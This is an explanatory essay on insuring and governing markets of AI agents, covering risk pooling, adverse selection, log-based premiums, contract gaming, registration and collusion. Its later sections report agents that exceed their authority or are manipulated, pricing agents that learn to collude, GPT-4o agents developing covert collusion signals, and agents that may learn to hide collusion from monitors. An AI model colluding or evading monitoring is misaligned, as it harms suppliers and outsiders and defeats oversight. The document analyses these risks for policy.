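Deposits and damages deter carelessness only if the seller has enough money to lose, and many sellers won't have enough. An insurer agrees to cover a seller's possible losses in return for a regular premium. It can compensate victims whom the seller could not pay, and pool the risks of many firms so that none needs a large reserve. It can also supervise the firms it covers, and has a reason to do so because it pays for their failures.

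These functions don't always go together. An insurer that pays every claim and inspects nobody compensates victims well but may make sellers more careless. A deposit compensates victims without pooling risk.

### Pooling ten thousand agents

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100 in a given year. The average loss is 1 per agent, but a firm with one agent will lose either nothing or 100, so it needs a reserve of 100 to be sure it can pay. If the failures are independent, the average loss across the pool has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. A premium of 1.3 per agent covers the year's claims in more than 99 years out of 100. The pool needs 13,000 in total, compared with 1 million if each agent had its own reserve.

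If any two agents' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 3.1. The formula for a deposit that backs several promises also applies here and gives a variance of 99 × (0.1 + 0.9/10,000), where 99 is the variance of one agent's loss. A larger pool shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the standard deviation would still be about 3.1 with a million agents.

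A shared flaw could produce this correlation. Suppose that 0.5% of agents fail in 39 years out of 40, but in the other year a defect in a common model makes 20.5% fail. The average is still 1%. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the variance that remains in such a case however large the pool is. It is q(1 − q) times the squared difference between average losses in bad and ordinary years, where q is the chance of a bad year. Here the variance is 1/40 × 39/40 × 20² = 9.75, so the standard deviation is again 3.1.

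An insurer that charges 1.3 per agent collects 13,000 a year. In an ordinary year it pays out 5,000 and keeps 8,000, so its accounts look excellent until the bad year, when it owes 205,000. An insurer that starts with no capital will go bankrupt if the bad year comes within the first 24 years, which has a probability of about 46%.

### Who buys cover

Pooling also requires safe firms to share a pool with risky ones. Suppose each firm has 100 and might lose 75, with a 5% chance of loss if it has good safeguards and 20% if it doesn't, and insurers can't tell the two apart. The fair price of full cover is 3.75 for a safe firm and 15 for a risky one. If half the firms are risky, a single policy for all must cost about 9.4. If firms dislike risk and value money by its square root, a common assumption in economics, a safe firm will pay at most 4.9, so it goes without insurance. Only risky firms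 remain, and the price rises to 15.

In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out that competing insurers would instead offer two policies, one with full cover for 15 and a cheap one with so little cover that risky firms don't want it. The cheap policy costs about 0.74 and pays just under 15 of a loss of 75. Risky firms get full cover at a fair price, while safe firms bear about four fifths of their own losses only because they can't prove that they are safe.

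Even this arrangement fails when risky firms are rare. If they make up 5% of the market, both groups prefer a single full-cover policy priced at 4.3 to the pair of policies. But a rival can then draw away just the safe firms by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, so no set of policies survives competition.

Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that firms know their own risk and insurers don't. A firm that has never tested its agent may not know its risk either, and an insurer that runs its own tests could know more than the firm. The problem would then shrink, because the insurer could offer each safe firm full cover at a price close to 3.75.

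### Deductibles and careless sellers

A firm with insurance has less reason to take care. Suppose a missing clause in a contract summary costs the customer 100. Careful summaries lead to a successful claim 1% of the time, and careless ones 20%. Without insurance, being careless saves the seller 3 per order but adds 19 in claims on average, so the seller takes care. With full cover, the insurer pays those claims, so the seller gains 3 per order by being careless.

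A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. To keep this seller careful, the deductible must be at least 3/0.19, or about 16. The insurer pays the other 84, so the seller is still well protected against honest mistakes.

A deductible stops working when customers rarely discover bad work. If only 3% of careless summaries lead to a claim, the deductible would have to be 150, more than the whole loss. The seller would then be careless with or without insurance. An insurer could still help by checking the work itself, for example by covering only sellers whose logs record three passes over each contract.

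The firm must also be able to pay its deductibles. A thousand careless orders would lead to about 200 claims and 3,200 in deductibles, slightly more than the extra profit of 3,000. If the owner has already taken the money out of the firm, the deductible does not deter carelessness.

### Insurers that don't know what they cover

Most insurers are not yet supervising AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI agents nor exclude them. Insurers may therefore have to pay for failures they never priced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature system for governing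 autonomous agents.

The July 2026 report has 37 authors, many of whom have a commercial interest in its conclusions. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, or the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them contributed to particular parts and don't necessarily endorse the rest. The report's estimate that good insurance could add $200 billion to US output over ten years deserves particular caution, because it comes from adjusting a country's "AI preparedness" score in an International Monetary Fund forecast, and the underwriting company assumed the size of the adjustment itself.

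The evidence on whether agents are becoming easier to insure is mixed. From 2023 to 2025, the company's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mix very different events. The worst incidents, however, are becoming more expensive, from the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about refunds in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths by 2025.

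The report's strongest argument is that failures could be correlated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could reach thousands of insured firms at once. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. A flaw in a widely used tool or protocol, or a court ruling that makes many firms liable on the same day, could have a similar effect. Agents may also react to one another in a chain, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such interactions full-time.

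This risk is reduced because each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and most agent developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops responding, because software can detect that and switch. It helps much less when a model keeps answering but overlooks the same type of renewal clause in every contract.

For now, insurers limit their exposure with exclusions and payout caps, typically in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues believe a large company could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They want insurers to share an incident database, model possible catastrophes, support technical standards and agree on clear policy wording. Insurers should also test agents repeatedly instead of sending a questionnaire once a year, and base prices on the results and on how much a firm uses its agents.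 They should monitor agents during the policy and investigate the cause of every serious claim.

The main obstacle to a shared claims database is that each insurer would rather keep its data to itself. Trout and colleagues reply that old data soon lose their value, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. This is a good reason not to withhold claims data, but it also makes a shared database less useful.

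### Exclusions and new policies in late 2026

In January 2026, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber insurance. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly the new AI exclusions apply.

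Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use the exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. Filings show only what insurers may use. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, said that actual use would become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

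These exclusions matter less for contract summaries than the headlines suggest, because general liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage and harms such as libel, and a bad summary usually costs the customer only money. A firm that sells summaries needs professional liability or "technology errors and omissions" cover, which pays when a technology service fails a customer.

Some insurers now offer such cover explicitly. In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition announced wording that covers a technology business when an error in its AI's output makes the business liable to a customer, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). Coalition argues against moving AI into a separate policy, but its competitor Cowbell is doing so. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)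 describes a policy for US businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. It applies after an "AI Incident", for example when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated.

| What goes wrong | Cover that might apply |
|---|---|
| A summary omits a clause and the customer sues the seller | Coalition's errors and omissions cover |
| Someone manipulates a buyer agent into paying 60 when its limit is 8 | Cowbell's cover for direct transaction losses |
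| An agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a large computing bill | Cowbell's cover for runaway costs |
| A thief uses stolen credentials to run AI models at the firm's expense | Either |

Cowbell's announcement lists claims for discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage, but not a customer's purely financial loss, so the cover may suit buyers of agent services better than sellers. The British market is also moving towards covering AI explicitly. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that the insurer CFC has added AI to its intellectual property policy.

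Firms may still find it hard to know what their insurance covers. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". A buyer agent that asks a seller for proof of insurance should therefore check which losses the policy covers, not only that a policy exists.

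### Setting premiums from an agent's logs

Insurers usually price a policy from years of past claims, but there are very few for AI agents. Xu and colleagues propose using the agents' logs instead. Their method scores each action on five features, including how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect and how uncertain its result is. The score for how hard an action is to undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the total because it leaves nothing to undo. The method then combines the score with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

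Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer. A flat price differed from the expected claim by $17,700 per job on average, while a price based on the logs differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers left when they could, and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering financial firms alone. This is the adverse selection that Rothschild and Stiglitz analysed, and prices based on logs prevented it in the simulation.

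Accurate prices alone did not reduce losses. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs fell by 72% when the insurer also used the logs to stop or review dangerous actions before they happened. This required reviewing 18.8% of jobs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same protection.

Adding a large charge for the worst cases to premiums didn't keep the insurer solvent either. With the charge, premiums covered all claims and costs in 79.8% of simulated periods, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought cover.

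The pricing result is weaker than it looks because no real insurance claims were available. The test instead calculated losses from the same features of the logs that set the premium, which makes a small error almost inevitable. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these calculated labels, but that supports the reasoning behind them more than the dollar amounts. A test against real outcomes, using 5,000 coding logs, was less impressive. A randomly chosen risky job scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

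The method also works much better for an agent that can delete a database than for one that sells contract summaries. The summary seller mostly reads documents and writes text, so its score would probably be close to zero, even though a missing clause can cost the customer thousands. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, and say that general-purpose agents aren't insurable in this way.

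### Contracts that are harder to game

A firm that knows how its insurer sets prices can change its behaviour to pay less. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies a policy that charges for each risky action when the agent takes it, and identifies five ways to avoid the charge.

| How a firm avoids the charge | Term that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Splits a large action into many small ones | The charge depends on the running total |
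| Chooses the agent's fallback action after seeing the charge | The contract fixes the fallback in advance |
| Spreads actions over several accounts or agents | The insurer adds up everything under common control |
| Uses a model whose commands are often unreadable, so they escape the charge | A fee for each unreadable command |
| Declares a reliable model and runs a worse one | A penalty if the agent's behaviour doesn't match the declared model |

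In Chen's example, a customer service agent pays out $1,000 in refunds. The insurer charges 50% of anything above $100 in each session, so a firm that spreads the refunds over ten sessions of $100 pays nothing. If the insurer instead charges 50% of the total across sessions, the firm pays $500 however it divides the refunds. The rate for a less reliable model is 70%, so a firm that falsely declares the better model saves $200. If the insurer detects this 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667, to deter it. Dividing the gain by the chance of detection also gives the minimum deposit for a careless seller.

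Chen proves that honest behaviour is the best choice when all five terms apply. The proof assumes that the insurer can tell which accounts belong to the same owner, which is very hard in open registries of agents. It also assumes that the firm runs one model for the whole period, that every profitable lie has some chance of discovery, and that the insurer can collect the penalty.

In tests with real models, Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, produced unreadable commands about 36% of the time in 25 runs, while the reliable models never did. If such failures cost nothing, a firm could prefer the worse model because it triggers fewer charges. Chen calculates that the firm would lose about 5,800 per step with a reliable model and 500 with one that always fails. But a firm facing those numbers would not buy a policy. The charge in the calculation is about five times the typical loss from a destructive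 action, so the example mostly shows what happens when insurance is far too expensive.

### Insured Agents

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose building insurance into the protocols that agents use. An insurer, which may itself be an agent, puts up a deposit on behalf of the seller agent and charges it a premium. In return, the insurer can inspect the seller's private logs, for example through a secure enclave. The seller may also leave a smaller deposit with the insurer as a deductible. A claim then proceeds in four steps:

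1. The seller agent behaves honestly or cheats.
2. The buyer sees its loss and decides whether to claim.
3. The insurer checks the logs and either pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the buyer can drop the claim or escalate it. To escalate, both sides post a bond and a verifier decides. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Insurers could specialise. One might test whether an agent resists manipulation and another might check its spending limits, while a main insurer relies on their results and posts the final deposit. A new seller could then gain buyers' trust by passing these audits, without first building a long record.

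Write L for the buyer's loss, G for what the seller gains by cheating, B for each bond and F for the verifier's fee. S_A is the seller's deposit, S_I is the insurer's deposit, and V is the value of the seller's future business. Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium under three conditions:

- 2L + B > F, so that the buyer will pursue a valid claim;
- S_I ≥ L, so that the insurer can pay;
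- S_A + V > G, so that the seller loses by cheating.

The proof works backwards from the buyer's decision to escalate. A buyer with a valid claim gets L + B − F by escalating and −L by giving up, so it escalates under the first condition. The insurer expects this, so it pays at once to avoid losing its bond, the fee and its reputation. The seller therefore expects every valid claim to succeed, so its payoff from cheating is G − S_A − V, which is negative under the third condition.

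The insurer's deposit guarantees compensation, but it doesn't appear in that third condition, so by itself it does not deter the seller. A careless summary gains the seller 3. If the seller is about to leave the market, V is 0, so its own deposit has to be more than 3, the same as without an insurer, however much the insurer has posted. Hu and Chen argue that insurers with money at risk will inspect sellers before covering them and raise premiums for risky ones. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for the scheme, but the model contains no step in which an insurer inspects a seller or sets a premium, so the theorem doesn't prove that this supervision works.

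The proof also assumes that the buyer always notices its loss and the verifier never makes a mistake. If only 20% of careless summaries lead to a correct verdict, the third condition becomes 0.2 × (S_A + V) > 3, and the seller needs more than 15 at stake. The model also leaves out the insurer's advantage in a credence service, where it can read the logs and the buyer can't. Suppose the loss and each bond are 6 and the fee is 10. A buyer that wins gains 12 and one that loses pays 16, so it will escalate only if it thinks its chance of winning is at least 57%. The insurer can refuse a valid claim and hope that the buyer's estimate is lower.

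The first condition seems to contain a mistake. The proof counts the buyer's loss L when the buyer gives up, but when the buyer wins it counts only the compensation. Counting the loss in both cases would change the condition to L + B > F. With a loss of 6, a bond of 2 and a fee of 10, the published condition holds (14 is more than 10) but the corrected one fails (8 is less than 10). The proof also charges the fee to both the buyer and the insurer, whereas the rules make only the loser pay. If the winner pays no fee, a buyer with a valid claim always gains by escalating, so the condition isn't needed. The theorem therefore still holds, but only if the verifier is perfect.

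### When an insurer reduces harm

Insurance makes firms less careful, but supervision by the insurer can make them more careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the second effect is larger. Trout wrote the article while at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

Whether insurance makes firms more careful depends on how careful they would be without it. If they already had the right incentives, an insurer could only weaken them. An insurer can help when firms are careless for reasons such as having too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, racing rivals for customers, expecting a government bailout, or being overconfident.

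Suppose a firm has assets of 500, and one careless summary in 500 leads to damages of 3,000. Carelessness then causes average damages of 6 per order. But the firm can't lose more than 500, an average of 1 per order, so it gains by being careless and saving the 3. Suppose its customers then insist on full insurance. An insurer that can see from the logs how many passes the firm makes will charge it about 6 per careless order and almost nothing per careful one, so the firm will take care. If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge the same either way, so the firm stays careless and no longer risks losing its 500.

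Insurers can also refuse cover, require particular safeguards, or reject claims after gross negligence. Some do research on safety or lobby for stricter rules. Critics point to insurers that have set prices too low to win business, encouraged customers to comply only superficially, or helped them hide damaging information from courts.

Trout expects insurers to do the most good where a catastrophe could harm people who never dealt with the firm. Insurers have less to add for small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish bad sellers by leaving. That argument is weaker for credence services, whose customers may not know they have a bad seller. An insurer with access to the logs could therefore be useful even for cheap summaries, if inspection costs little enough.

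Trout and colleagues describe several encouraging historical cases. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire risks, and its mark later became part of the law. Insurers also funded an institute that crash-tests cars. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in models from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, partly because manufacturers redesigned cars to get better ratings.

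In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers and the doctors' professional society pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute that inspected their plants and collected incident reports. An insurer they jointly owned gave discounts to operators that did well, and serious accidents became much rarer.

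None of these comparisons shows how much of the improvement came from insurance, because technology and regulation were also changing, and Trout and colleagues chose them as successful precedents. In each case, though, insurers or operators shared information instead of competing over it, and they could count the harm they wanted to prevent. Many missing clauses, unlike fires or deaths, will go unnoticed and never appear in any insurer's records.

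Cyber insurance is probably a closer comparison because its risks also change quickly and can affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues describe years of unclear wording and weak data in that market.

### Paying for failures that come together

In the bad year, someone has to provide 205,000 for the pool of 10,000 agents. The possible sources differ in who pays and in whether they give anyone a reason to prevent the failure.

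| | Who pays in the bad year | Who has a reason to prevent it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Firms and their customers | Firms, up to the value of their assets | No help when many firms fail at once |
| Reinsurance | Insurers of other risks | Reinsurers, if they set conditions | Reinsurers may hold the same risk many times |
| Mutual pool | All members | Members, who can inspect one another | Members may fail together |
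| State backstop | Taxpayers | The state, if it sets conditions | Firms may rely on a rescue |

Exclusions protect the insurer best. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the providers of the underlying models. This may be necessary to keep insurers solvent, but it leaves firms without cover for the failures they can least control. The exclusion can also be hard to apply, because after each loss someone has to establish whether the model or the firm's own set-up was at fault.

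A reinsurer takes over part of an insurer's losses for a fee. In this example it would pay 192,000 in the bad year, since premiums cover the first 13,000. If it kept that whole amount in reserve and capital cost 10% a year, the reserve alone would cost 1.92 per agent, almost twice the average loss. A reinsurer with 50 unrelated contracts of this size, on risks such as storms and earthquakes, would rarely have to pay on more than four in the same year, and a reserve for four costs only about 0.15 per agent. But if all 50 contracts cover agents that run on the same model, the cost returns to 1.92. Reinsurers therefore need to know which models their customers' agents use, and Trout and colleagues found that nobody tracks this systematically.

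A mutual pool is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. It can keep a smaller reserve and charge each member another 19.2 after the bad year. This works for owners of nuclear plants, who can't disappear, but a seller agent could leave without paying and return under a new name. A pool of the few large model developers would be easier to keep intact, and its members could fix the flaw that caused the losses.

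Trout recommends something close to this for catastrophic risks. The law would require the main developers to insure against these risks, preferably through a specialised mutual, and would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns. A mutual with so few members would spread the risk poorly, so it would be useful mainly for supervising them. Developers might also hesitate to show their competitors how their models fail.

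Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. Investors could take on a little more of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens.

A state can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years, which no pool can do. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and large building projects and airlines came to a halt until governments intervened. A government backstop agreed in advance could prevent a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. If it were free, it could make developers less careful, so the state would have to charge for it or require inspections, as any other insurer should.

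## Public rules for agent markets

Ratings, deposits and private judges do little to protect outsiders, because they mostly rely on one of the traders to complain. For example, one company's agent can buy a thousand fake product reviews from another's. Both sides are happy with the deal, so the buyer leaves a good rating and nobody claims the seller's deposit, but the people who believe the reviews lose money.

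They also do little to stop their operators from raising fees or shutting out rivals, as a marketplace could if it had the only useful record of sellers.

Private institutions also have too little reason to stop failures that spread from one market to another. Suppose someone has tampered with a tool that five marketplaces use. The first marketplace to notice could pause trade and warn the others at a cost of 1,000. This would save each of the five 400, or 2,000 in total, but the marketplace that paused would have a net loss of 600. A state can require the pause or share out its cost.

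### Registration, records and licences

Hadfield and Koh argue that agents will need a system of legal identity, which they currently lack. They point out that states built such systems for people and firms long ago. Qin rulers in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to help them tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, which makes others willing to deal with them.

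A rule could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. In the contract summary example, the seller's firm would register its agent, and the buyer agent would check the register before ordering. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and that users are giving agents increasingly broad instructions. Full liability would therefore need new law, and it might discourage firms from using agents at all.

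*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility of banning trade with unregistered agents. Regulators could then expel an agent by revoking its credentials. The ban would be hard to enforce against people who run agents on their own computers. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Revocation is also difficult without a central authority, because nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid.

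A register also needs rules about what to record and how long to keep it. Long records help buyers punish cheats, but they can also lead buyers to crowd around a few established sellers. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 result by the economist Harry Pei on markets where traders can manipulate their own records. In these markets, cooperation always breaks down if traders stay for a very long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. Software agents can stay indefinitely, which is a good reason to keep records where the agents can't edit them.

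Hadfield and Koh also consider licences, which would require special training and testing for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. A seller of contract summaries might well need one. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should issue licences. Regulators can judge a car by testing the finished product, but to judge an advanced AI model they may need to know how it was trained, and developers keep that secret.

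### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Registration makes someone answerable for a failure but doesn't stop the failure from spreading. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses how strongly agent markets and the human economy should be able to affect each other, which it calls permeability. It predicts that agent markets will emerge by accident and be highly permeable unless someone intervenes. A crash among trading agents could then spread quickly to the human economy.

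One proposed barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose agents' owners hold 10 million in this currency and all try to sell after a panic. If the rules let them exchange only 2% a day, at most 200,000 leaves on the first day, which gives regulators time to find out what went wrong. But the limit also makes it harder for a firm that sells summaries to pay for computing, which it has to buy with ordinary money. Owners who fear they won't be able to get their money out may also sell earlier.

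A currency barrier stops only financial losses, so it wouldn't help a company bound by a clause that its summary left out. The paper accepts that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since an agent economy's value lies in what it does for people outside it.

Separation would also require nearly all currency issuers, exchanges and payment companies to apply the limits, though each would gain customers by ignoring them. x402 and AP2 already connect agents to ordinary payment systems, so regulators would have to undo connections that firms use. General separation therefore looks unlikely, though separation could work for trials. The paper recommends supervised pilots with a narrow purpose, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles.

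*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of supervision for markets that remain connected. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, automated judges could temporarily freeze an account or a payment, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Marketplaces would have to keep records that nobody can alter. The monitors could fail together with the traders if both run on the same models.

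### Controls that no single organisation can apply

The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for Australia's industry department sorts agent systems by who is able to control them.

| Setting | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A firm's drafting agent passes summaries to its checking agent | The firm |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Buyer and seller use a marketplace whose terms bind both | Each firm for its own agents, the marketplace for what passes between them |
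| Open environment | A buyer agent finds an unknown seller on the web | Each firm for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |

A firm can use different models to check each other's work, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

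A marketplace can also limit the harm when many agents react to the same signal at once. Suppose two sellers have 500 customers each, and one cuts its price slightly. The other's 500 buyer agents may all switch within seconds. The cheaper seller can't serve them all, so it raises its price, and all 1,000 agents leave for the other. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the trade, along with automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. A fixed one-hour delay would give people time to react, but the agents would still all switch at once. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to an hour, about eight would switch each minute, and the seller could adjust its price before it was overwhelmed.

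In open environments, nobody can impose such a delay or pause trade on several platforms at once. Reid and colleagues note that an operator who tried might have no legal protection against claims for the interruption. They also find no widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which helped make encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. They think a government-funded standards body might be the best organiser, but none had taken this on by August 2026. The framework identifies these gaps without recommending any policy.

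### When shared information helps a cartel

Public records that expose cheats can also help sellers keep prices high. Suppose two sellers share 100 orders per round, and each summary costs 4 to produce. If both charge 8, each makes 200 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 7.9 wins every order and makes 390 a round, until its rival notices and starts a price war that leaves neither with a profit. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, both sellers do better by keeping the price at 8 as long as d^k is at least 0.49, where d is the discount factor.

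The condition for careful work was almost the same. d^k had to be at least 0.6, where k was the number of orders a careless seller could fill before the first bad rating. Faster news therefore makes both careful work and collusion easier to sustain. If the rival needs ten rounds to notice a price cut, collusion requires a d of at least 0.93. If it notices after one round, a d of 0.49 is enough.

Market rules should treat agents' track records differently from their prices. A register can publish failed tests, unpaid awards and proven frauds at once, while sellers quote prices privately and the marketplace releases only average prices, some months later. This is harder on a blockchain, where anyone can see the amount of each payment. Publishing prices doesn't always reduce competition. In the simulated job market AI-Work, agents bid lower when they could see the previous round's winning prices.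 The risk to competition is probably greatest where the same few sellers meet repeatedly.

A price above cost is also weak evidence of collusion, because the margin may give sellers a reason to be careful. When d is 0.9, a summary that costs 4 to produce has to sell for at least 4.33 to keep its seller careful. A price of 8 would need some other explanation.

Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Reid and colleagues report a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments in which independent AI agents also settled on prices above the competitive level. One possible reason is that the algorithms stop experimenting before they learn that a price cut would be profitable. The petrol stations' software did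 not use language models, but simulations with language models have also produced high prices. In another experiment, GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple signals of the kind they would need to collude covertly.

### Purchasing agents that agree a maximum price

Buyers can also collude. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The company that deployed it could face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the deal.

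Suppose the main buyers' agents agree to pay at most 4.5 for a contract summary instead of 6. A careful seller's profit falls from 2 to 0.5. A seller whose costs are 5 leaves the market, and the gain of 5 on every summary it would have sold is lost. The lower price may also hurt the buyers. At a price of 6, careful work is worthwhile for a seller if d is at least 0.6, but at 4.5 the minimum rises to 0.86. Sellers with d between 0.6 and 0.86 now do better by being careless.

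In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including price fixing by buyers as well as sellers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against California sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets. Suppliers who win such a case can recover three times their loss. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements to fix purchase prices. Companies can sometimes buy jointly and openly, particularly if their combined market share is small.

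How the agents arrive at the limit of 4.5 matters a great deal.

| What happens | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| The agents exchange messages and promise not to pay more | Illegal, if a court treats the agents' promise as the companies' own |
| Each agent watches the others' bids and learns not to raise its own | Usually legal, because there is no agreement |
| The buyers knowingly use one supplier's agent, which sets the same limit for all | Possibly an illegal agreement organised through the supplier |

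The law is least certain when agents have made a promise that no human knew about. The rules on electronic contracts attribute an agent's deal to the company using the agent, but they don't settle whether the company has broken competition law. The case in the second row, where buyers' agents learn to coordinate without an explicit agreement, is a gap in the law, since suppliers lose just as much as they would from an explicit one. The simulations and the petrol station study concern sellers, so they don't show how readily buyers' agents would learn to do this, though the incentives are similar.

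Reid and colleagues suggest that firms monitor their agents' messages and reasoning, and that marketplaces look for prices or bids that move together. They warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitors detect, because the agents may learn to collude in less visible ways. They note that firms profit from their own agents' collusion, so marketplaces have to require these controls.

A marketplace may not want to stop all collusion. If it keeps 5% of each sale, it earns 0.3 from a summary sold at 6. When buyers collude to lower the price to 4.5, it earns only 0.23, so it has a reason to stop them. When sellers collude to raise the price to 8, it earns 0.4, so it has a reason to ignore them as long as sales don't fall too much. This is a strong argument for giving a public authority access to the marketplace's data.

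### Agents that write the rules

Some designers want to prevent abuses of power by dividing the governance of an agent market among separate bodies. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose that agents make the detailed rules, ordinary software carry them out, and people judge disputes.

Suppose many firms' agents share a budget for summarising a large archive of contracts. Any agent can propose a way to divide the work, but the proposal needs at least five sponsors. At least 60% of the agents must then vote, and each ranks all the options. A program checks that the winning plan stays within limits that people have set and agents can't change, then turns it into a smart contract. Agents bid for the jobs, and software checks the results and releases the money. If something goes wrong, a panel of at least five people can freeze an agent or take its owner's deposit.

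The reasoning is that people can read the rules another firm's agent helped to write, even though they can't inspect how it thinks. Each owner also has a reason to control its agent because the owner bears the penalties. Ruan and Zhang argue that if most owners act reasonably, the whole market will too. Price-fixing is a problem for this argument because each agent may serve its owner perfectly while together they harm outsiders.

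The design has its own weaknesses. Every agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford deposits for a hundred agents gets a hundred votes. The software checks for groups that vote alike, but members can vary their rankings to avoid detection. The system also relies on four kinds of administrative agents, which Ruan and Zhang assume are trustworthy.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing the human panel would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, and conclude that nobody would find it worthwhile. That conclusion holds only if the briber can take less than the bribe costs. Someone who could take the project's whole value would still keep 20% to 33% of it after paying the bribe.

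None of this has been properly tested, and Ruan and Zhang describe all their claims as hypotheses. They planned an experiment of 40 runs with 200 agents each, comparing the full system with three weaker versions. Their pilots showed that the experiment was feasible, but used only five agents and simulated contracts. Even the planned experiment would replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules.

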